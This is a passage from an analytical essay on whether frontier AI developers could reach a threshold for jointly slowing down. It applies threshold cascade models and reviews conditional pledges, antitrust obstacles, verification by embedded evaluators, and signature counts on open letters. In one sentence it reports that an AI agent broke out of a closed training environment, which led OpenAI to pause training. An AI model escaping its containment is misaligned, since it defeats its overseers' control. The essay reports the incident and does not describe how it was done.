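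In these simulations, members who acted before their threshold was reached rescued some cascades that would have failed and never ruined one that would have succeeded. Unexpected successes therefore usually happened because someone moved early, while unexpected failures usually happened because of who was in the group. Companies probably move early less often than rioters, since slowing down takes a deliberate decision. OpenAI's pause after the July breach may be the closest example of a company moving early, and it did not start a cascade.

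In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, the physicist José Fontanari (2026) works out exactly how Granovetter's original model behaves in a group of any size. He assumes that one member acts unconditionally and everyone else has a randomly drawn threshold. The probability that participation stops at exactly k members is the product of three factors: the number of ways to choose the k − 1 recruits, the chance that those recruits can bring one another in step by step, and the chance that everyone else does not join.

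If thresholds are spread evenly, the formula for a group of N is

P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × k^(k − 2) / N^(k − 1) × (1 − k/N)^(N − k),

where C(N − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the recruits. Take six companies, one of which has slowed down unconditionally. Each of the other five is equally likely to need one, two, three, four or five companies to have slowed first, or to refuse whatever happens. The formula then gives:

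| Companies that end up slowing down | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 6 | 17% |

Even a forecaster who knew this distribution of thresholds perfectly, which no real forecaster does, could say only that the coalition has a one-in-six chance of including everyone and a two-in-five chance of never getting a second member. The average outcome is just under three companies, which is one of the less likely results. For a group of 100, the chance that everyone joins falls to 1 percent.

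Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in a follow-up also called *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, allowed more than one member to start. With evenly spread thresholds, the chance that everyone joins equals the share of the group committed from the beginning. If two of six companies committed unconditionally, the chance would be one in three, and if three did, it would be one in two. Each new unconditional commitment raises the chance by the same amount, so success never suddenly becomes likely.

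Other distributions do produce a sudden jump in participation. When thresholds cluster around the middle of the range in a very large population, Ishikawa and Fontanari found that the jump comes when one person in nine is committed at the start. Slightly below that share, participation stalls at around a quarter of the population, and slightly above it everyone joins. At exactly that share, about half of the populations stall and half reach full participation, even though all of them drew their thresholds from the same distribution. The range of starting shares where the outcome is uncertain narrows with the square root of the population, so it is about ten times as wide for 100 people as for 10,000. Knowing that a small coalition is "just short" of its threshold may therefore be little help in predicting what will happen.

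The order of recruitment matters as much as the number of willing members. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026), Fontanari's November paper, shows that a large cascade can be extremely unlikely simply because it has to avoid every gap of the kind that stopped Granovetter's altered crowd. This corrects his suggestion in June that the step-by-step path stops mattering in a very large group, so that a cascade succeeds if enough people have low enough thresholds. For example, if one company has slowed down and each of the other five would follow any two, none of the five moves, even though all of them are willing.

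With only a handful of companies, then, it can be more useful to know which company would move next, and whether those that have already moved are enough to meet its threshold, than to have a good estimate of average willingness. The models assume that members' thresholds are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers. An accident like July's could lower several companies' thresholds at once, and a breakthrough by one developer could raise the others'.

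### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a way to predict tipping points without measuring any thresholds. They expect a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances. For example, a lake close to turning permanently murky takes longer than a healthy one to clear after a storm stirs it up. Because each disturbance lasts longer, successive measurements become more alike, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. New disturbances also add to earlier ones that haven't yet faded, so the variance of the measurements rises.

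*Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (Kuehn, Martens and Romero, 2018) gives the mathematics for the simplest case, in which a stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish. If μ is the system's distance from that point, small disturbances fade at a rate proportional to √μ, and the variance is proportional to 1/√μ. When μ falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, disturbances take ten times as long to fade and the variance rises tenfold.

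They then looked for both signals in about 477 million Twitter messages from the last seven months of 2009. For each hour, they calculated how often people used the hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas, then measured variance and autocorrelation over windows of 50 hours. Both rose before all three holidays. The variance also grew at close to the rate theory predicts for several kinds of tipping point for Halloween and Christmas, but not for Thanksgiving.

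All three events had dates that everyone knew in advance. People mention Halloween more often as it approaches because they know the date is near, which differs from joining something because others have joined. Kuehn and colleagues chose known events as a first step and left open whether the signals would appear before an unforeseen one. They also point out that someone who saw only the early data and did not know about the holiday would have to allow that a spike might never come. Because they tested the signals mainly on events that did happen, their results give no likelihood ratio.

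A coalition of companies produces very little data that these methods can use. Membership might change only a few times a year, and a window of 50 monthly readings would take more than four years to fill. By then the companies, the models and the politics would all have changed. Signature counts provide more data, but they almost never fall, so there are no recoveries to measure. News coverage and social media posts form long series that rise and fall, but they measure attention, which can surge after an accident without making any company more willing to slow down. A sudden shock could also push a coalition past its threshold before it had come close, leaving no gradual approach to detect.

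Andreoni and colleagues suggest testing early-warning signals in experimental societies like theirs. Researchers could attempt the same transition many times and count how often variance rises even though the transition fails.

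## Reading developers' conditional pledges

Of all the indicators, a conditional pledge comes closest to a developer's own description of its personal threshold. Pledges are easy to misread, though, because a sentence can sound like a promise and still leave out most of what would make it one. Five questions help to find the gaps:

1. Who will act?
2. What will they do?
3. On what condition?
4. Who decides whether the condition holds?
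5. What would breaking the pledge cost?

Here is an invented pledge that answers all five. Company A will train no model with more than 10^27 operations for six months, starting on the day a named auditor certifies that companies B and C have accepted the same cap. If A breaks its word, it forfeits a billion-dollar deposit. An outsider reading this would know A's threshold (B and C together) and could find out whether B and C had met it. The pledges developers made in 2026 were much looser.

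### Anthropic and OpenAI in June

In its June pledge, Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if "other developers" near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes this to mean that a market leader is prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors do too. That reading is generous. Slowing down is different from pausing, and Anthropic didn't specify how much it would slow down or how long it would pause. "Other developers" could mean two rivals or all of them. The words "we expect" also make the sentence a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, so Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

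Anthropic knew that details were missing. It wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and it planned to spend the following months discussing coordination with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies. Its condition that developers in several countries take part seems to refer to China, although Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, might technically satisfy it.

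Anthropic would lose some reputation and little else if it broke the pledge. One reader, commenting on *When AI builds itself*, a forum post linking to Anthropic's essay, suggested that the company could in effect sell the right to sue it. Anyone who paid Anthropic 100 billion dollars within a week could sue if it broke or changed its safety policy in the next five years. The price is unrealistic, but the idea is sound, because a pledge is more believable when somebody else can penalize the company for breaking it.

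OpenAI's statement the following week committed it to even less. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes a post in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an international organisation that would let "the world" take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say who would decide when slowing was needed. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This implies a stop, but OpenAI again does not say who would call one.

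Events in August showed how little such wording commits a company to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks after the July breach and was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing the release of a model called Astra after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Although a frontier rival had publicly slowed down for safety, Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic broke no promise, since the June sentence referred to "developers", OpenAI was only one, and nobody had verified its pause. But an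 observer who had read that sentence as "Anthropic will slow down if OpenAI does" would have been wrong.

OpenAI's safety framework also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI. This sets a threshold for leaving a coalition rather than joining one. If several developers have such clauses, one defection could undo a coalition that took months to assemble.

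### The September essay and the nine hours after it

Only one of the three steps in Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to anything. Under that step, outside evaluators will get offices, access badges and company laptops, as Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI made the same commitment. Amodei wants the evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

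This is a fairly good pledge. It names the company and the act, it has no condition, and evaluators who lost their access could say so publicly. But it commits the company only to inspection, which doesn't slow development.

The two steps that would slow AI development depend on actors other than Anthropic. In the first, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. In the second, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Neither is a pledge Anthropic could break by itself, since both require others to act.

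Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the responses on 12 September:

| US Eastern time | Person | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | Amodei | Published the essay |
| About 11:00 a.m. | Musk | Wrote "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman | Wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7:00 p.m. | Hassabis | Wrote that "the direction is correct" but the details need work |

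None of the three men who replied promised to do anything or stated any conditions. Hassabis may not have been able to commit his company. He chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, but Sundar Pichai signed the White House accord for Google.

Musk's reply is the most informative because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman's was less surprising because he had already said in July, as Axios reported, that "we may have to pace" AI development.

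Three endorsements in nine hours could be a small cascade, in which each makes the next easier, but they could equally have a common cause. Berkowitz notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that legislators had begun to think cracking down on AI would win votes, so a public turn towards safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules it had no part in writing. Under that pressure, executives would probably have endorsed the essay whether or not they meant to slow down, which puts the likelihood ratio not far above 1.

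Altman also said in an interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. A company gives up more by delaying a stock-market listing than by posting on X. But the interview took place the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so Altman can't have been responding to it, and companies postpone listings for many reasons.

### Two proposals on 30 November

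In early September, Pachocki called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 22 November he proposed that developers adopt shared limits on capability. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

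They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would presumably bar developers from going below a set score without proof of safeguards.

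A measure such as perplexity would help with the question of who judges, because an outsider could check it. Perplexity scores are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text, no model has seen that text in training, and the testers correct for differences in how models divide text into units. A low perplexity also does not show whether a model would, for example, break into another company's systems.

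Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. They said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses their whole post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This seems about right as a description of what OpenAI had bound itself to, but too harsh on the idea, which would become a usable pledge if someone set a numerical limit and named someone to judge compliance. Altman and Brockman do call it a commitment that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether it was giving up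 that control.

A second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the two passages that give numbers. The law would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days as an experiment.

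Anthropic will accept 14 days for each new model whatever its rivals do, and it supports 60 to 90 days if the law binds everyone. The difference, 46 to 76 days, is the part of its restraint that depends on others. These figures are probably the best evidence of its threshold that Anthropic published in 2026. But because a law would bind all frontier developers at once, we can't tell from them how many rivals would have to join before Anthropic went beyond 14 days. It might accept 30 days if OpenAI alone did the same, or it might stay at 14.

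Häggström, a mathematician who wants the race to stop altogether, finds the offer close to worthless. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. The delay would be shorter if progress continued during the waits, which is possible because Anthropic has promised only to keep its newest model out of such research and could carry on with older ones.

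Anthropic disclosed a larger sacrifice in the same essay. It had postponed pre-training of its next model, the first and most general stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Investors did not obviously punish these decisions,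 since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early that day, though a single morning's price has many causes.

A six-week delay passes the test of cost, but it is weaker evidence about the coalition because Amodei attributed it to Anthropic's own security and alignment work and did not make it conditional on anyone else. It suggests that Anthropic can bear a delay of that length and so would not oppose a coalition asking for six weeks.

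The second essay also makes Anthropic seem less willing to pause. In June the company expected to pause temporarily if its rivals did. In November Amodei wrote that he still thinks "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions can be reconciled, since a short pause at the frontier is much narrower than a halt to AI development, but Anthropic's conditional support for a pause is less certain than it was in June. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could not tell whether that condition held, because it concerns what the company believes.

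Set side by side, the main texts look like this:

| Text | Act | Condition | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Slow down or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do so | Not named |
| Amodei, September | Admit embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Keep to shared capability limits | Developers agree on the limits | Not named |
| Amodei, 30 November | Wait 14 days | None | Possibly the evaluators |
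| Amodei, 30 November | Wait 60 to 90 days | A law requires it | Possibly an agency |

The unconditional commitments are small and fairly easy to check. Most of the restraint developers offer is conditional, and the terms are vague or depend on someone else passing a law.

### Five sincere pledges that start nothing

Suppose all this vagueness disappeared, and five developers, A to E, had each published a clear and sincere pledge. A will slow down if one other developer does, B if two others do, C if three others do, and D and E each if all four others do.

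If all five developers slow down, each sees the other four doing so, every condition is met, and nobody has a reason to leave. If none slows down, no condition is met and nobody has a reason to start. Both situations are stable, so an observer who found the pledges compatible and checked nothing else might wait years without seeing a slowdown.

Now change E's condition from four others to five. The group has only four other members, so E is waiting for somebody outside it, perhaps a Chinese developer. Even if all five have already slowed down, the coalition falls apart:

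| Still slowing down | Others that each one sees | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 4 | E, which needs 5 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | D, which needs 4 |
| A, B, C | 2 | C, which needs 3 |
| A, B | 1 | B, which needs 2 |
| A | 0 | A, which needs 1 |

The average pledge now requires 3 others to take part, up from 2.8. The change decides the outcome even though it barely moves the average, as in Granovetter's example of the rioters.

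Return to the original five, with nobody slowing down, and let one developer drop its condition and go first. The result depends on which one it is:

| Developer that goes first | Developers that follow | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A (needed 1 other) | None | 1 |
| B (needed 2) | A | 2 |
| C (needed 3) | A, B | 3 |
| D (needed 4) | A, B, C, E | 5 |
| E (needed 4) | A, B, C, D | 5 |

The most willing developer is the least useful one to go first. If A, the most willing, goes first, nobody follows, because every other developer is waiting for more than one to join. If E, the most reluctant, goes first, A joins second and the rest follow in turn. If Anthropic is among the more willing developers, as its statements suggest, it could slow down without any rival following, even if every rival's pledge was sincere. A similar move by the most reluctant developer would matter much more.

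Amodei has a reason to think that a willing leader can influence other developers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and he reports that after a few such conversations the other companies become much more interested in that practice. In the terms of the example, recruits lower the other developers' conditions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but argues that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much candidates care about it. The mechanism also seems likely to work better for practices that are easy to adopt than for a delay of several months.

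A simpler option is for all five developers to sign an agreement that takes effect only when the fifth signs, much as the National Popular Vote compact takes effect only once its member states hold a majority of electoral votes. No developer would then have to slow down before the others. A pledge to slow down once others *have signed the same terms* is compatible with this, but a pledge to slow down once others *have slowed down* still requires another company to go first. Anthropic's June essay contains both versions. The company expected to slow down if others "also did so", but it described a credible pause as several developers "agreeing to stop under the same conditions".

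### Antitrust law

A signed agreement among competitors is also what lawyers worry about most. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

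Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be kinder to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

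The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds. Felstead ranks three versions:

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
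|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal outright |

Felstead points out that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. The more fully a joint pledge covers the five questions, the greater the legal risk of signing it. Vague language is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, since a sincere company with careful lawyers might write in a similar way. But antitrust law does not excuse all vagueness, because nothing in Felstead's analysis would stop a company from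 stating how long it would itself be willing to pause.

A statute would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to comply with a law are not conspiring. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a general inquiry into collaboration among competitors, could also issue guidance on safety agreements. Either step would make later pledges easier to interpret, because companies could safely be specific and would have one less excuse for being vague.

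### Cheap talk and Sacks's dare

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. A developer that wanted only to look responsible, or only to slow down its rivals, could have published almost everything that the sincere developers did. Some insiders think this has happened. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

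A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, such as by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. On 12 September, the Trump adviser David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Häggström makes nearly the same demand from the opposite side of the debate. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

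The dare is a good test of whether a developer would slow down alone, but it reveals little about whether the developer would slow down with others, because a company that is waiting for its rivals and a company that will never slow down would both refuse. All five sincere developers in the example would refuse. A refusal should therefore only slightly lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a company would slow down with others. Acceptance is much stronger evidence, since an insincere company has little reason to accept the losses from slowing down alone.

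Both companies have since done part of what Sacks asked. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. Constantin quotes its statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic adopted its delay and its 14-day wait. Neither company waited for a law, but OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, and Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose.

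Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) lists his examples, which include exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and rules that apply only to the most advanced models. This is a reasonable answer on behalf of start-ups, but the leading companies might still welcome a truce among themselves, which could save each of them money and preserve their current ranking.

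A developer's motive matters less than this argument suggests for judging how close the threshold is, because a developer that slows down for selfish reasons still counts towards the others' conditions. Motives become important later, when one member has to decide whether to stay after another has cheated.

### Verification and China

Anthropic's June pledge depends on being able to check what rivals do, and embedded evaluators are a first step towards that. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In November, The Straits Times reported METR's finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic had just called for slower progress and might have preferred to keep this quiet, which suggests that the evaluators had real access and were free to publish what they found.

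Different promises need different evidence. To check a 14-day wait, evaluators would have to see which models the company's researchers were using, and employee-like access might well show them that. To check a cap on training, they would need records of how the company used its computers, including any it rented elsewhere. Evaluators inside one company reassure its rivals only about that company, and only if the rivals trust them.

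No comparable access exists in China, and there is little sign of demand for it. When the American executives endorsed pacing in September, Berkowitz wrote that no one in China was having the same kind of moment. None of the endorsers was Chinese, so an observer has no pledge from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot to analyse and should not assume that these companies have an achievable threshold for joining. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline does not verify how fast anyone is training models.

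In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If that lead were six months (an invented figure) and Chinese developers did not slow down at all, four six-week delays would use up most of it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in his second essay that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also wants to keep export controls in place.

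Whether a slowdown requires China's participation depends on its length. A delay of a few weeks per model doesn't require it, because American companies could slow down together and still be ahead. A long pause probably does, and Anthropic treated Chinese developers' participation as necessary in its June conditions. The claim that "nothing can happen without China" is therefore probably right about a long pause but may be wrong about short delays.

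### Acts that would show a pledge to be costly

A developer would reveal the most by responding to a rival's move. If OpenAI adopted a 14-day wait and Anthropic then lengthened its own to 30 days, observers would see a personal threshold at work for the first time and could put a number on it. They would also learn something about Anthropic's threshold if it did nothing after OpenAI matched the 14 days.

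An early test comes in January 2027, because Anthropic has said it will postpone pre-training again if its safety work is not ready. When it first delayed, Anthropic was partly guessing what rivals would do in the meantime. A second delay, after a competitor had released a stronger model, would be much better evidence of its willingness to slow down, because Anthropic would know what it was giving up. The same is true of any company that withholds a finished model while losing customers to a competitor.

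A developer could also hand over some control by signing a contract that lets an outside evaluator halt a training run, putting down a deposit that it loses if it breaks a limit, or giving somebody the right to sue. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, its shareholders may already be able to sue if it makes false statements about what it has done, though a statement that begins "we expect" is much harder to sue over.

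A company would sacrifice less by specifying the missing terms of its pledge, but this would still help observers. If it named the rivals it was waiting for and the length of the slowdown it would then accept, it would give up some bargaining power and make it obvious if it later backed out. A company can also add a new condition whenever an old one is about to be met. If OpenAI and Google accepted verified limits and Anthropic replied that it now needed Meta as well, observers would have learned very little about Anthropic's threshold from its June pledge.

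## Reading open letters and public signature counts

Most people who sign open letters about AI will never decide how fast anyone trains a model. Their signatures matter only indirectly, by changing what legislators, employees or executives expect.

A signature shows that someone agreed with a statement when they signed it. Signing takes about a minute, and most people risk nothing by doing it. Organisers rarely know how many people saw the request and ignored it. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", advertises that its YouTube creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, so even 300,000 signatures would be only about one for every thousand subscribers.

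The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letters of March 2023 and October 2025, verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. These checks help establish that the signers are real, but do not show whether they would do more than sign.

Signers may not agree on what they have signed. The October 2025 letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes one signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describing the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". According to thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".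 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball's objection matters more to a forecaster, who can't count the signatures as support for any particular limit on AI development, though Tegmark is probably right about how campaigns begin.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatures on 29 March. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives a later total of 31,810. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Musk, who had signed the letter,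 announced a new AI developer, xAI, in July 2023.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement required nothing of the hundreds of people who signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the leading developers. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and all of them went on to release much more capable models.

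The May statement may still have created common knowledge, as its organisers intended. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who privately worried about extinction could now see that famous colleagues did too, and could voice that worry with less fear of seeming eccentric. A letter can therefore lower people's thresholds for speaking out even if it provides no evidence about a company's threshold for slowing down.

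An open letter can also embarrass people instead of emboldening them, and the signature count doesn't show which happened. thezvi was glad at first that the pause letter existed but now thinks this was a mistake, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

### The growth of the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the statement on 22 October 2025. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signers at release, and by that evening the statement had more than 15,000. Within days it had more signers than the 2023 pause letter. The count was almost 65,000 at the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute's next monthly newsletter, *Congress Considers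 Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), put it above 120,000 after "just over one month". In mid-June 2026, the institute's website showed 134,015.

These totals give the following approximate rates:

| Period | New signatures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 23 to 31 October | 50,000 | 5,600 |
| November | 55,000 | 1,800 |
| 1 December to 17 June 2026 | 14,000 | 70 |

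The October and June totals alone give a rate of 6,500 signatures a day in October and an average of about 300 a day afterwards. About four-fifths of the later signatures arrived in November, so the rate after November was far below that 300-a-day average.

The latest counts conflict. In July 2026, the counter on the website for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That was over 60,000 fewer than a count from a month earlier, and it is unlikely that so many people had withdrawn their names. The counter had probably stopped updating, since 71,390 is about what the total would have been in early November 2025. Whichever figure is right, growth had nearly stopped by the summer. The executives' endorsements of pacing in September would have been a good test of whether signing could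 take off again, but both counts predate them.

### How petitions usually grow

To judge whether that decline reflects anything about the coalition, we need to know what is normal for petitions. The best evidence comes from the British government's petition websites, where researchers automatically recorded every public petition, including the thousands that failed.

Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, followed 8,326 petitions between 2009 and 2011. The government promised a response to any petition with 500 signatures, and 534 of them, or 6 percent, reached that number. Of those, 230 reached it on the day they opened. The median time to reach it was two days, and only 31 petitions took more than a month. Each extra 100 signatures on the first day was associated with a final total about 4 percent higher.

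A replacement site set higher targets of 10,000 signatures for a response and 100,000 to qualify for a parliamentary debate. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, found that 0.7 percent of 19,789 petitions reached the first target and 0.1 percent the second. Half of all petitions had only one signature. Those with 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. So big petitions start fast, but we can't tell from this how many fast starters later stalled.

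If people were waiting for others to sign, successful petitions would grow slowly at first, then accelerate as the total passed more people's thresholds. Yasseri and colleagues found no slow phase, even in hourly data. They concluded that signing takes so little effort that many people are willing from the start, and the organiser's main problem is reaching them while the petition is new. If the same is true of AI letters, the total mostly measures how many willing people heard about the letter, and is a much weaker indicator of whether anyone became more willing.

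Their model describes this growth as

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t)),

where N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, μ is the appeal of the particular petition, and r(t) is how well the site as a whole spreads petitions of that age. The product μ × r(t) is the number of new signatures that each existing one brings in during the next hour. On the British site, r fell to 0.1 percent within ten hours.

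The same calculation works for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, with days instead of hours. After launch day, its signature count grew by about 18 percent a day in October, 2 percent a day in November and 0.06 percent a day from December to June. If the October rate had lasted through November, the count would have passed 8 million.

The decline in new signatures shows that signing did not become self-sustaining. A signature total can stall while agreement grows, so the decline does not show that fewer people agreed with the statement. The polls released with such letters measure agreement better. The decline is also weak evidence that a coalition of developers is far from its threshold. Almost every petition fades, so we would expect this one to fade whether the developers were near it or far from it, and the likelihood ratio is near 1.

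A second surge months after launch would be more informative because it would be unusual. Only five of the 534 successful petitions on the Downing Street site took more than four months to reach 500 signatures. An observer would still have to rule out a new advertising campaign or a celebrity endorsement as the cause.

### What counters and trending lists do

People may also sign because they can see that others have. The British sites always displayed each petition's total, so signing can't be compared with a period when totals were hidden. But in March 2012 the government added a trending list to its homepage, showing the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) compared signing before and after the change.

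The list did not increase the total number of signatures. The daily total fell from about 11,800 to 7,300, perhaps because the site was no longer new, but signatures became more concentrated on a few petitions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every petition gets the same number of signatures and close to 1 if a single petition gets them all, rose from 0.85 to 0.92. The number of petitions with more than 100,000 signatures rose from 3 to 14. The researchers think some visitors came looking for something to sign and chose whatever was popular.

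More petitions can reach an impressive total even if people sign no more often than before. Letters about AI probably compete for some of the same signers, and a prominently displayed signature count could draw people to one letter at the expense of another. Adding up the totals of several letters is also a mistake, because it counts enthusiasts once for every letter they sign.

Targets also affect signing. On the first British site, people seemed less eager to sign once a petition had its 500 signatures, and on the second, petitions rarely grew much after 100,000. Signing slowed because the petitions had earned what the government promised at those numbers, not because support happened to run out there.

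### When a new kind of signer matters more

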